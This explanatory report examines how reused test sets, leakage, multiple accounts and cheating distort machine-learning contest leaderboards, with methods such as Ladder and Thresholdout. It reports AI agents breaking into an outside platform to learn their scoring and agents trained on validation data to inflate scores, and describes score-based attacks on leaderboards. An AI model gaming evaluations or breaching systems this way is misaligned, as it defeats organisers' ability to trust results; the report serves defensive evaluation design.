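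The step is hard to choose in advance because a one-point step may suit the first week of a contest but hide all the progress in the last. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a parameter-free version. It compares the new model, case by case, with the previous best and reports the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. The required improvement shrinks as the models become more alike. If two models disagree on 200 of 4,000 cases, the new one must get about 15 more of those 200 right than the old one, a gain of roughly 0.4 points.

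They replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo-quality contest through this version. The ranking barely changed, with a few swaps of one or two places in the top ten, so the defence did little harm to honest entrants. That contest had shown almost no overfitting, so the replay is not evidence that the defence prevents it.

There is no proof that the parameter-free form works. Its hurdle corresponds to a significance test at about the 0.15 level, and Blum and Hardt call their use of the test heuristic. Zheng found a simple way around it. The entrant submits a labelling that is half yes and half no, then swaps one yes with one no at each attempt. When both changes are right, the submission gains two correct cases, while the standard error of so small a change is only √2 cases, or about 1.4. The gain clears the hurdle, so the entrant keeps the change, and the score gradually rises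 over repeated attempts.

Multiple accounts also weaken the Ladder, because each account has its own record to beat. Zheng's error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. An entrant who opened a new account for every submission would see every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard.

### Small test sets and added noise

Biomedical contests often have only a few hundred patients, and *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) found that the Ladder could fail badly on so little data. The paper simulated 120 cases, split about equally between training, public and final sets, with 1,000 measurements per case, none of which had any real connection with the outcome.

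The entrant first submits 1,000 models, each using one measurement. The last model to set a record on the Ladder must contain a measurement that fits the public cases by luck. The entrant keeps it, tries adding each of the other 999, and again looks for the last record. Ten rounds of this take almost 10,000 submissions. By the end, the record scores have leaked enough information to bring the mean squared error on the public leaderboard down to about 0.4. The expected error on new data is still close to 1, no better than always guessing the average.

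Chaibub Neto and colleagues responded by adding noise to the reported score. Their method, LadderBoot, draws random samples from the public cases, with repeats allowed, and reports the average score over those samples. With ten samples, the noise hid most of the useful records, but with 1,000 there was too little noise to stop the attack. An entrant can also average the noise away by submitting the same model many times, so the organiser still has to reject duplicates and cap submissions. The team suggests that a contest that would otherwise allow three attempts might safely allow 30 or 300, but those figures are illustrations, and the team found no theoretical limit for its setting.

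In theory, adding noise also makes the error shrink faster as the test set grows. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to any score the algorithm reports. The error then shrinks roughly as n^(−0.4), compared with n^(−1/3) for the original algorithm, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many cases instead of eight. Hardt also proves that no algorithm can beat the original rate if the scores it reports stay close to the actual test scores, so the improvement requires some distortion of the reported scores.

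The proof suggests a stronger attack on the plain Ladder. An entrant who already knows the answers to some easy cases could deliberately get them wrong at first, then correct a few with each submission. Each score would set a new record, so the Ladder would report it, and the entrant could learn about the hard cases from the remaining variation. In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, or 4.7 points for 4,000 cases, mostly neutralised the underlying majority vote. With that much noise on a public leaderboard, entrants could see whether they had made a large advance, but the scores couldn't separate leading teams half a point apart.

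### Thresholdout

Thresholdout protects a holdout from an analyst who keeps checking results against it. It comes from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, and it uses the training data to avoid giving away information about the holdout. The analyst may study the training data freely but can query the holdout only through the algorithm:

1. Compute the model's score on the training data and on the holdout.
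2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added to it, report the training score.
3. If they differ by more, report the holdout score plus noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

An analyst whose model has not overfitted learns only that its training score was about right. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. Here the noise limits how much any single test case can influence the answers, which limits how closely the next model can fit random quirks of the holdout set.

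The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer lies within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the budget. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) puts the number of safe reuses at roughly the square of the holdout size.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases with random labels, so no model could truly beat 50% accuracy. Their analyst selected 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables, checking each against the holdout. With an ordinary holdout, the resulting model appeared to be more than 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, the estimate stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy, although the settings were looser than the proof requires.

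The method is less convenient for a prize contest. The organiser must also score every entry on the training data, where a model that has memorised those data will score close to 100%. Its holdout score will be lower, so nearly every submission will use up some of the budget. Hardt notes that the Ladder gives better accuracy for leaderboards. *Adaptive data analysis via subsampling* describes a different approach, which answers questions from random subsamples of the holdout and limits how much information each answer can contain.

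### When the leaderboard shows several scores

Blum and Hardt suggest that their Ladder algorithm may explain why reusing a test set is often harmless in practice. Researchers who react only when a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect already following its rule. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when there is more than one way to be best.

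A test can have several criteria that users may weight as they like. Each weighting has its own record, so many more submissions can set one. With k submissions and any fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for reliable best scores still grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k. For 10,000 submissions, log k is only about 9, though the proof of this result doesn't give the multiple.

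Allouah and Duchi also attacked four public benchmarks for language models. They generated thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two existing models, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only overall scores, and only those that set a new record, the combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials on average. The figure rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard showed task-by-task results for each entry unless an earlier one had done at least as well on every task. The combination never came first on the held-out questions. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and the paper does not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

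A security contest has good reason to measure the detection rate for each category of explosive, since TSA certifies scanners separately for each one. Publishing these rates during the contest would give entrants more scores to overfit to, but the organiser can avoid this by computing them after entries close.

### The winner's score is too high even when the test is used once

Hiding the private scores until the deadline prevents adaptive overfitting to them, but the winner's score will still be too high on average. The entry that comes first is likely to have been lucky as well as good, and its reported score includes that luck.

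The best score on a shared test set can overstate a model's accuracy even if nobody overfits, because choosing the highest score favors lucky entries. Suppose 149 entries, the number submitted in the second round of the DHS body-scanner contest, all have a true accuracy of 92% and make independent errors. On 4,000 private test cases, each score has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. The best of 149 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.65 standard errors above the mean, so the winner should score about 93.1%. On new data, the same model would be expected to score 92%.

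Real entries tend to fail on the same cases because their builders use the same training data and similar methods. They therefore share much of their luck, so chance separates the winner from the rest by less. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1−ρ). Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, estimate a correlation of 0.36 from published work on image-recognition models. That would reduce the excess from 2.65 standard errors to about 2.1, or 0.9 points.

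In their simulations of larger contests, 1,000 entries each have a true accuracy of 90% and are scored on 3,000 cases. The expected winning score is 91.73% if the entries' errors are independent and 91.40% if they are correlated. Winning scores vary more from one contest to the next when errors are correlated, so an unusually lucky winner can look almost as good in either case. If the entries instead differ in true accuracy by up to 2.5 points, the bias in the winning score falls to about one point.

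The bias is worse when threats are rare. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated a test of 3,000 cases with only 51 positives, the same proportion as in a real skin-cancer contest. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. All 1,000 entries had a true AUC of 0.90, but the winner scored 0.956 on average.

Luck affects the ranking too. In the 3,000-case example, a new model with a true accuracy of 91.1% would be clearly better than the 1,000 others, but it would have only about a one in ten chance of reaching the score expected of the luckiest of them.

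An organiser can try to calculate a correction to the winning score. Møllersen and Holsbø pull all the scores toward a common value until the best score in a simulated contest matches, on average, the real winning score. For a Kaggle contest on obesity risk with 3,558 teams, this lowered the winner's estimated accuracy from 91.16% to 90.50%. The correction depends on assumptions about how the entries are related, and in simulations where the true value was known, the corrected estimate was still too high.

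Scoring only the winner on new cases requires no such assumptions. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites several studies showing that selecting a model on a holdout set and then reporting its score on the same data inflates the estimate. A fresh test uses separate data for selection and reporting. With one frozen model and 4,000 new cases, Hoeffding's margin of ±2.2 points applies again. This is a reason to keep a sealed test set, which an independent party holds and never shows to any developer.

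## How much do competitors overfit the public leaderboard in practice?

Competitors usually overfit the public leaderboard very little. In large Kaggle contests, the top entries' private scores are typically within about one percentage point of their public scores. In some contests, the rankings changed sharply between the public and private leaderboards, but most of these contests had very few test cases or drew their public and private cases from different periods. There is less evidence about tests that contain few real threats, and about AI agents that can try far more models than people can.

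### Scores from 120 Kaggle contests

Roelofs and colleagues carried out the largest study of this question, examining 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle scored 34 of the contests by accuracy, 40 by AUC and the rest by three other measures. It also released the submissions' public and private scores, and the team estimated the adaptivity gap by subtracting the private score from the public score.

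They first plotted each submission's private score against its public score for every accuracy contest. Without overfitting, the points should lie near the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. If overfitting were widespread, later submissions would keep improving on the public score but not on the private one, and their points would fall below the diagonal. In 33 of the 34 contests, the submissions followed the diagonal closely.

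Next they looked at only the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. Part of these submissions' lead is luck, so a small drop in their private scores is likely even if nobody overfits. In two of the four contests with the most submissions, the top entries' public and private scores still matched closely. Public scores were about a point higher than private scores in the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge and about a point lower in a speech recognition contest.

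Finally, the team compared the gaps with those that chance alone would produce. Their null model, which assumes no overfitting, fixes a submission's number of mistakes and divides the test set at random into parts of the original sizes. The p-value is the probability that such a division gives a gap at least as large as the real one. With the Allstate contest's 59,657 public and 139,199 private cases and accuracies around 55%, the gap for one submission would have a standard error of only 0.24 percentage points, so a one-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

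If nobody had overfitted, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the four largest contests had too many small ones. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest p-values, followed by all submissions together, and then by each team's first submission. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, because a team submits its first model before it has received any scores. But the null model assumes a separate random split for each submission, whereas real entrants share one. Many entrants also use the same software, so one uneven split can produce many small p-values at once. Some overfitting probably occurred, but its effect on accuracy was small.

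Five of the 34 accuracy contests had unusually large average gaps between public and private scores. The largest gap was in a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, whose organisers confirmed that the split between public and private data was not properly random. Another contest had only 90 public cases, and two had private sets of 209 and 100 cases. The fifth had about 4,000 cases, but they were all brain recordings from the same seven people.

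Roelofs and colleagues do not count these five as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap narrowed among the best entries. That is reasonable for their question, but an agency's own test could easily have the same faults. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of cases as n/(1+(m−1)ρ), where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.1, the 4,000 brain recordings would be equivalent to about 69 independent cases. A contest that scans each volunteer many times has the same problem, so its organiser should count people as well as scans.

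### What an average discrepancy of 5–10% means

A more recent figure sounds worse. Bönisch and Losaria report that public and private scores across all Kaggle contests differ by about 5–10% on average. For each contest they calculate:

discrepancy = 100 × average of |public − private| ÷ (highest public score − lowest public score)

The 5–10% discrepancy is a percentage of the range of public scores, not a loss of 5–10 points of accuracy. If public scores in a contest run from 50% to 94%, a 5% discrepancy is 2.2 percentage points.

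The formula also mixes noise with overfitting. It ignores whether a score rose or fell, so lucky and unlucky changes add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a contest has 2,000 public and 4,000 private cases, and all the models are about 90% accurate. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.66 points between a model's public and private scores. If the public scores span 10 points, the formula gives a discrepancy of 6.6% even though nobody has overfitted. If one more entrant submits a broken model that stretches the range to 50 points, the discrepancy falls to about 1.3%.

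The 5–10% figure includes gaps in the opposite direction from overfitting. In the photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt replayed, which had 3,600 public and 8,400 private cases, the top 50 submissions did slightly better on the private ones. Blum and Hardt think the public set happened to contain more hard examples. The figure also includes contests that took their private data from a later period, where a gap may reflect a change in the world. It therefore reflects how much scores move for any reason, and the study by Roelofs and colleagues is better evidence about overfitting.

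### How ranks can change when scores barely do

Small changes in scores can cause a large shakeup in the rankings. Suppose 500 teams finish a contest with scores spread evenly between 91% and 93% on both leaderboards, so each tenth of a point contains 25 teams. One team scores 92.5% on 2,000 public cases and 91.8% on 4,000 private ones. The drop of 0.7 points is about one standard error, which chance could easily produce, but it moves the team from about 125th place to about 300th.

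Scores can also fall without changing anyone's rank, as would happen if the private cases were much harder and every team lost ten points. Roelofs and colleagues left ranks out of their study because crowded leaderboards can produce large rank changes without overfitting, although the contests with notable rank changes were generally the ones they had already identified as faulty.

Small private sets make ranks even less stable. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a leaderboard for search software that used 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. Across 1,000 resamplings of the queries, the entry that led the public leaderboard ranked third or fourth on average on the private queries, depending on the measure, and its rank varied more there than on the public ones.

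Noisy scores also make it harder for entrants to choose which model to enter. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports one entrant's results from a Kaggle contest on reasoning puzzles. The entrant's best private score, 0.860, came from a model with a public score of 0.844. A reference model scored 0.856 in public but 0.832 in private, so anyone choosing by public score would have picked the weaker model. The entrant attributes this drop to overfitting, but a drop of 2.4 points would not be unusual by chance if the public and private parts of the test set each held only a few hundred cases.

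### What caused the large shakeups

The RSNA-MICCAI brain tumour contest, which asked entrants to predict a genetic feature of a tumour from MRI scans, had too little data. According to Bönisch and Losaria, it had only about 310 samples, and its scores were almost indistinguishable from those of random submissions. Even if all 310 had been in one test set, an accuracy near 50% would have had a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. When no model is much better than guessing, the leaderboard order is mostly luck and will change when the models are tested on new cases.

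Entrants in the M5 Forecasting contest predicted 28 days of Walmart sales, and the private leaderboard covered a later period than the public one. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years, so many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by between 1.02 and 1.05, which improved their public scores. But sales did not rise as expected in June 2016, and these teams' forecasts were too high. Some teams in the public top 100 dropped a long way, while some that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

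M5 was also partly a case of tuning to the public score, which had encouraged teams to keep the multiplier. But the multiplier would have kept working if sales had followed their usual pattern. The mistake would not have shown up if the public and private test sets had been drawn at random from the same month.

The Optiver stock-price contest, which tested models on live market data after entries closed, had the largest gap between public and private scores of the contests Bönisch and Losaria recorded. Public scores became nearly perfect while private scores improved only gradually. They present this as a warning about overfitting to a fixed test set. But a change in the market could also have contributed to the gap, and the two leaderboards alone are not enough to separate the two causes.

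*Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023) describes a clearer example of tuning to the public score. One entrant wrote a program that automatically submitted five slightly altered models a day, the most the platform allowed. One of them took first place on the public leaderboard by luck, but the entrant came seventh on the private one. The organisers learned about the program only by finding the entrant's blog through a web search. The private leaderboard worked as intended, and the entrant's fall of six places was far smaller than the movements in M5.

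### Why the effect is usually mild

The majority-vote attack in the previous section shows that reusing a test set can do far more harm than this. The speech recognition contest received 24,263 submissions and had only 3,171 public cases. An attacker with that many random labellings could raise the public score on a two-class test of that size from 50% to about 99% without learning anything about the task. Yet the contest's top entries did slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones.

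One possible explanation for why competitors overfit the public leaderboard so little is that submission limits stop any single team from learning much from it. These limits do slow down a deliberate attacker, but they can't be the whole explanation. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* reports an experiment in which AI agents developed models for eight machine-learning tasks, checking their scores on the same validation data up to several hundred times. Validation data are labelled cases that guide the choice between models, much as a public leaderboard does. In the experiment, scores on the validation data stayed close to scores on a separate holdout throughout.

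Another explanation is that entrants build similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image-recognition models on the ImageNet benchmark. An average pair of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Trying another similar model therefore gives entrants less chance of finding a lucky fit.

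However, the proven benefit of similarity between models is modest. For a test set of 50,000 images, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that accuracy estimates are within one point for up to about 257,000 models, all fixed in advance. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold, which is a small gain because the margin of error grows so slowly with the number of models. Mania and colleagues obtain a much larger gain only by adding an assumption about how the models' predictions are related. Similarity probably helps, but the proof covers only part of what happens in practice.

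Having many classes may also protect against overfitting. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that it limits how far an attacker who doesn't know the labels can inflate a score. The protection weakens once the attacker has a good model, because that model can rule out most of the wrong classes. It is also unlikely to be the main reason for the Kaggle results, since AUC contests normally have only two classes and Roelofs and colleagues found much the same pattern in the 40 AUC contests as in the others. This evidence is rough because they lacked the case-by-case results needed to measure chance variation in the AUC contests, but it is encouraging for two-class tasks such as threat detection.

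*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tests the further idea that successful methods are simple to describe. A good model may result from hundreds of experiments, but its recipe might be little more than a type of network, a training method and a few settings. A recipe that short cannot contain the answers to thousands of test cases.

To test this, the researchers had one AI agent summarise another's best method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A new agent then tried to rebuild the model from the summary and the training data, without seeing the validation data or the original code. In 38 of 41 cases, its result was within 5% of the original or better. Without a summary, it did only as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information.

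The researchers also replaced the numerical scores with a yes or no on whether the agent's model had beaten the previous best. The agents did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. This agrees with Blum and Hardt's suggestion that researchers mostly react to clear improvements. Organisers may therefore be able to reveal much less on a public leaderboard without making the models worse.

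The mathematical guarantee for the short summaries is loose. With 5,000 validation cases and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token limit guarantees a score only to within about 20 points. The guarantee for the yes-or-no version is much tighter. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 cases, the reported accuracy is within 2.4 points of the true accuracy for the first model and within 4.7 points for the seventh. The agents' actual gaps on the classification tasks were at most 1.9 points.

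### How far the Kaggle results apply to security contests

Roelofs and colleagues chose popular contests, which tend to have large test sets. The four with the most submissions each had between about 158,000 and 1.8 million test cases. The researchers suggest 10,000 cases across both parts of the test set as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but note that a firm recommendation would need a broader study.

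That figure is too low when threats are rare. If 1% of the cases contain a weapon, the two leaderboards contain only 100 weapons in total. A small gap in accuracy could also hide a serious failure. A model that detected every weapon in the public part and none in the private part would lose only one point of accuracy, provided its false alarm rate stayed the same. An organiser should compare public and private detection rates as well as accuracy.

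The sample also excludes contests to predict a quantity instead of a class, such as M5 and Optiver, and covers only Kaggle. Most of the contests in it had random splits, which cannot reveal distribution shift. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse, because several of their largest gaps came from non-random splits.

### When AI agents compete

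*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI agent system on 30 past Kaggle contests, cites an earlier experiment in which agents often built a better model than the one they submitted. They would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final entries by test score instead of validation score.

In many earlier systems, the agents split the data themselves and reported their own validation scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced this setup and found that extra time did not help. The agents ranked above an average of 56.8% of human competitors after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. When the researchers fixed the split in advance, hid the validation labels and had a separate program do the scoring, the agents reached 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72.

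The team concludes that unreliable scoring caused the earlier decline, rather than agents memorising the validation data. As further evidence, they report that choosing the final model by the scores that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it by scores on data the search had never used. Heavy overfitting to the data used in the search would have made the second method clearly better.

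However, their changes removed several problems at once, including lucky data splits, programming errors that produced perfect scores, and any chance for agents to manipulate their own results. The experiment therefore does not show how much each problem contributed. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

Agents can overfit when they have the opportunity and are told to do so. In another part of *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, the researchers gave agents the validation cases and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, which made memorising more rewarding. Of 102 results where an agent set a new record, 38 were more than 10% better on the validation set than on the holdout set, often because the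 agent had trained on the validation cases. New agents working from short summaries could not reproduce any of these 38 results to within 5%. A contest that hides its test data and returns only scores prevents agents from training on that data directly, but agents could still make a score-based attack much easier to carry out, especially through many accounts.

The ARC Prize shows how an organiser can become unable to tell whether competitors have overfitted. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) discloses that about 10,000 scores had been reported on the same 100 private tasks, and calls this a significant risk. The tasks had not changed since 2019, and four contests had used them for interim scores. The 2024 contest also used them to decide its winners, so there was no separate private score to compare with the public one. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year.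 New methods account for at least part of the rise, but nobody measured how much came from reusing the tasks.

The organisers then replaced the test with a new version that has 120 tasks for interim scores and another 120 for the final ranking (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries, and the winner scored 24% on the final set. Separating the two sets prevents entrants from tuning to the final one, but with 120 tasks the standard error at the winner's score is still about 3.9 points, and fourth and fifth place were only 0.14 points apart.

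The new design did not prevent another kind of overfitting, which can happen without a leaderboard. The ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, their instructions did not mention colours or ARC, but the model used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that its training data included a lot of ARC material. They argue that a model can then do well on private tasks it has never seen because they are so similar to the public ones. They could not say how much this had raised scores, and a second hidden set made the same way would not reveal it.

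## Can leaks or cheating produce a winning model?

Leaks and cheating can both produce a winning model, and the private leaderboard scores often don't show it. Hiding those scores stops entrants from tuning their models to them. It doesn't help if the public and private parts of the holdout contain the same accidental clue to the answers, or if an entrant already has the private answers, as the winners of one Kaggle contest did in 2019.

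Leakage is information about the answers that reaches a model in testing but would not be available in use. It often happens without dishonesty. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) gathered 20 papers from 17 scientific fields that reported errors in research using machine learning. All 20 had found leakage, and the errors affected 329 studies. Because the survey included only papers that reported errors, it does not show how common leakage is.

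### How an honest entrant can win on a flawed test

The simplest leak is a test case that also appears in the training data, where a model can memorise the answer. If a model gets a fraction *a* of new cases right, and a fraction *d* of the test cases are duplicates that it always gets right, its score is *a* + *d*(1−*a*). If its true accuracy is 80%, then 1% duplicates adds 0.2 points and 30% adds 6 points. *SemEval-2025 Task 9* (2025), on a contest to detect food hazards, reports that seven entries were found in both the training and test data after the contest had started. It judges the effect minor because duplicates made up less than 1% of the data. That is reasonable, although 0.2 points can separate first place from second.

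Training and test data can also share people. If a volunteer carries a weapon in most of their body scans, a model that recognises the volunteer's build can often guess correctly without finding the weapon. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a test of prostate cancer models, cites research in which performance estimates were up to 41% too high when pieces of one patient's tissue images appeared in both training and validation data. Keeping all of a person's scans on the same side of the split avoids this problem, but merging datasets can bring it back. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, examined a mammography collection with two parts, each with its own official split. Within each part, no patient was in both the training and test data, but combining the parts put 31 patients in both.

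Competition data can accidentally reveal the correct answers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kaggle contest to find artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files one class at a time without resetting the timestamps, so entrants could tell a file's class from its timestamp. They had also generated the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the real background, which left a tiny but usable difference in the averages. An agency that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags could make the same mistake.

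Entrants may also find the answers, or hints about them, in public sources. In a contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data with summary statistics and a graph, and used it to their advantage. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020), on energy use in buildings, reports that the organisers believed one site's readings were private until contestants found them online. The organisers dropped that site from the private test data, so this leak did not affect the final ranking.

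Sculley and colleagues, who all work or have worked at Kaggle, argue that competitions are the best way to evaluate AI. But they also write that each contest "has more ways to go wrong than to go right", which is more persuasive because they have a stake in the format.

### A model that recognises the scanner

In the invented contest from the first section, the agency kept back 6,000 X-ray images of bags, 600 of which showed a weapon. Staff staged most of the weapon images in a laboratory, using scanner A, and collected most of the harmless images at an airport, using scanner B. The two scanners leave slightly different grain in their images.

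| Source | Weapon images | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A (laboratory) | 570 | 270 |
| Scanner B (airport) | 30 | 5,130 |

A model could raise an alarm for every image with scanner A's grain, regardless of what the bag contains. It would detect 570 of the 600 weapons, or 95%, and flag 270 of the 5,400 harmless bags, or 5%. Because the organiser divides the holdout at random, the model would score about 95% on both the public and the private leaderboard. It would never raise an alarm at the airport, where every image comes from scanner B.

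The organiser can expose this model by calculating the two rates separately for each scanner. The model flags every weapon and every harmless bag on scanner A and nothing on scanner B, so it cannot tell weapons from harmless bags on either machine. Real models are likely to combine some genuine detection with recognition of the scanner, which is harder to see. With only 30 weapon images from scanner B, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±25 percentage points on that scanner's detection rate.

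Toufah and colleagues recount a real example from medical imaging, in which a model predicted hip fractures from X-rays. A model could also identify the scanner perfectly from the images, with an AUC of 1.00. When researchers balanced the test set so that fracture risk no longer varied with patient and hospital factors, the fracture predictions were no better than chance.

Toufah and colleagues then looked for similar clues in six mammography datasets, using simple classifiers that were not given the diagnostic content of the images. In one dataset, no suspicious image had the same dimensions as any negative one, and a classifier given only the dimensions reached an AUC of 0.979 on the public copy. Even after resizing every image to the same dimensions, four summary measures of texture still gave an AUC of 0.847. Another dataset combined a collection in which 50.9% of cases were malignant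 with one in which 98.4% were, and a classifier given only the source collection of each case reached an AUC of 0.775.

### Cheating that the private leaderboard missed

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, ran a three-month Kaggle contest to predict how quickly animals would find homes. About 2,000 teams entered, and PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated the "well-deserved winners" that April. The winning team, BestPetting, scored 0.912 out of 1 and received $10,000.

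VICE's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Benjamin Minixhofer discovered the cheating nine months later, in January 2020. Minixhofer, who had come sixth while still at school, was helping the site put the winning models to use. He found that BestPetting had obtained answers to the test, probably by scraping them from a website, and had hidden them in its code under layers of functions with dull names like "process". According to the site's founder, the team used only some of the answers so that its score would look realistic. Minixhofer calculated that without the answers the model would have scored about 0.43 and placed roughly 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it considered mainly responsible.

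The private leaderboard could not reveal the fraud because the team had answers to the private cases too. The fraud was discovered only because someone tried to use the model, and an agency that stores its winning model without trying to use it would not have that chance to discover fraud.

A hidden test set also does little to stop entrants from exploiting the scoring rule. In the "Flavour of Physics" contest, which drew 673 teams, the top entries reached a perfect private score by bypassing extra checks meant to keep solutions physically sensible. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the organisers then examined the top 20 solutions and found several that had not bypassed the checks. The organisers had foreseen the risk and set aside a separate prize for the model that physicists judged most useful.

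### Multiple accounts and repeated attempts

ToothFairy2, a 2024 contest on labelling teeth and other structures in dental scans, counted only each team's latest entry. In *ToothFairy2 Challenge Winners Announced!*, Bolelli (2024) told entrants that the organisers had removed submissions from multiple accounts that used the same model and weights and differed only in how they processed the output. The removals changed the final ranking. The contest report, *Multi-Structure Segmentation in CBCT Volumes* (Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues, 2026), explains that the entries had identical results on many structures and test cases, which independently trained models would not produce. The account holders did not reply when the organisers asked for an explanation, so the evidence of a rule breach is strong but circumstantial.

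The copies mattered because ToothFairy2 ranked the entries on each measure and then averaged the ranks. Suppose team A beats team B on one measure and loses to it on another. Both have an average rank of 1.5, so they tie. Team A then enters a slightly worse copy of its model from a second account. The copy ranks between A and B on the first measure and last on the second. A still averages 1.5, but B's average worsens to 2, so A wins without improving its model.

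In other contests, extra accounts can help a team by giving it more chances to get lucky on the private leaderboard. Suppose each of a team's models has a true accuracy of 92% and the private test set has 4,000 cases. If the models' errors are independent, the best score from two final entries will overstate true accuracy by about 0.24 percentage points on average, and the best score from 20 entries across ten accounts will overstate it by about 0.8 points. Near-copies of one model would gain less because they share most of their errors.

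ToothFairy2's organisers could spot the copies because the results matched so closely. A careful cheat would submit models that differ more. Some participants in SemEval-2025 Task 9 also used extra accounts to get round a limit of one submission each. That task's organisers left suspicious accounts in place because they thought they could not find them all and that removing some would only encourage people to hide them better.

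The private leaderboard caught the automated resubmissions described in the previous section, which came from the 2014 HiggsML contest on detecting particles. Marot and colleagues show that a model's score in that contest was the highest point on a curve covering every possible decision threshold. The curve was jagged on the small public set, so the resubmission program could keep changing the model slightly until it hit a lucky peak. The larger private set gave a smoother curve without that peak.

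Attacks on a scoring system can go further when no part of the test set is kept private. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) describes a deliberate test of such an attack in a contest on cervical cancer screening, whose first stage scored every submission on the whole test set. The attack recovered all 512 answers from fewer than 100 scores and reached fourth place out of 848 without a useful model. In the second stage, the organisers used a larger test set and reported scores on only a fixed part of it, which prevents such an attack from recovering the answers to the rest.

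### When the entrants are AI agents

The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into an outside platform in July, apparently to learn how they were being scored.

A contest organiser therefore has to protect the scoring system as well as the answers. Sculley and colleagues describe contests in which entrants submit their models and the platform runs them on isolated machines with no network access. An organiser can also keep the answers off those machines and compare the predictions with them on a separate system that no entrant's code can reach. The organiser should also pay people to try to break the isolation before the contest opens.

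Running the models centrally also prevents entrants from seeing the test images. When an organiser publishes test data without labels, as SemEval-2025 Task 9 did, entrants can label it by hand and submit the results, and AI agents could make that much easier. But isolating the models would not have stopped BestPetting, because its submission already contained the answers.

### What reviews and audits can find

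Code review can find stored answers, forbidden data and calls to outside services, but BestPetting's code shows how well a determined team can hide them. Answers stored in a model's weights are even harder to find, because the reviewer has only millions of numbers to inspect. Minixhofer argued that Kaggle should make winners publish their code so that more people can check it. An agency might not want to publish the workings of a weapons detector, so it would have to pay for a thorough review instead.

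Retraining a model from its source code tests whether that code produces the submitted model. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes a contest for software agents that play Minecraft. The organisers planned to inspect the top teams' training code, run it themselves and check that the new agents behaved like the originals. Retraining would expose a team that had trained its model with forbidden data and then submitted clean code, but not answers hidden in the code, because the retrained model would contain them too. Training results also vary from run to run, so a small advantage from cheating could be mistaken for chance.

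Many entrants start from a model that another company has already trained, and retraining the entry does not repeat that original training. Sculley and colleagues write that every major language model they have tested shows detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test datasets. An honest entrant could therefore unknowingly start from a model that already contains the test answers.

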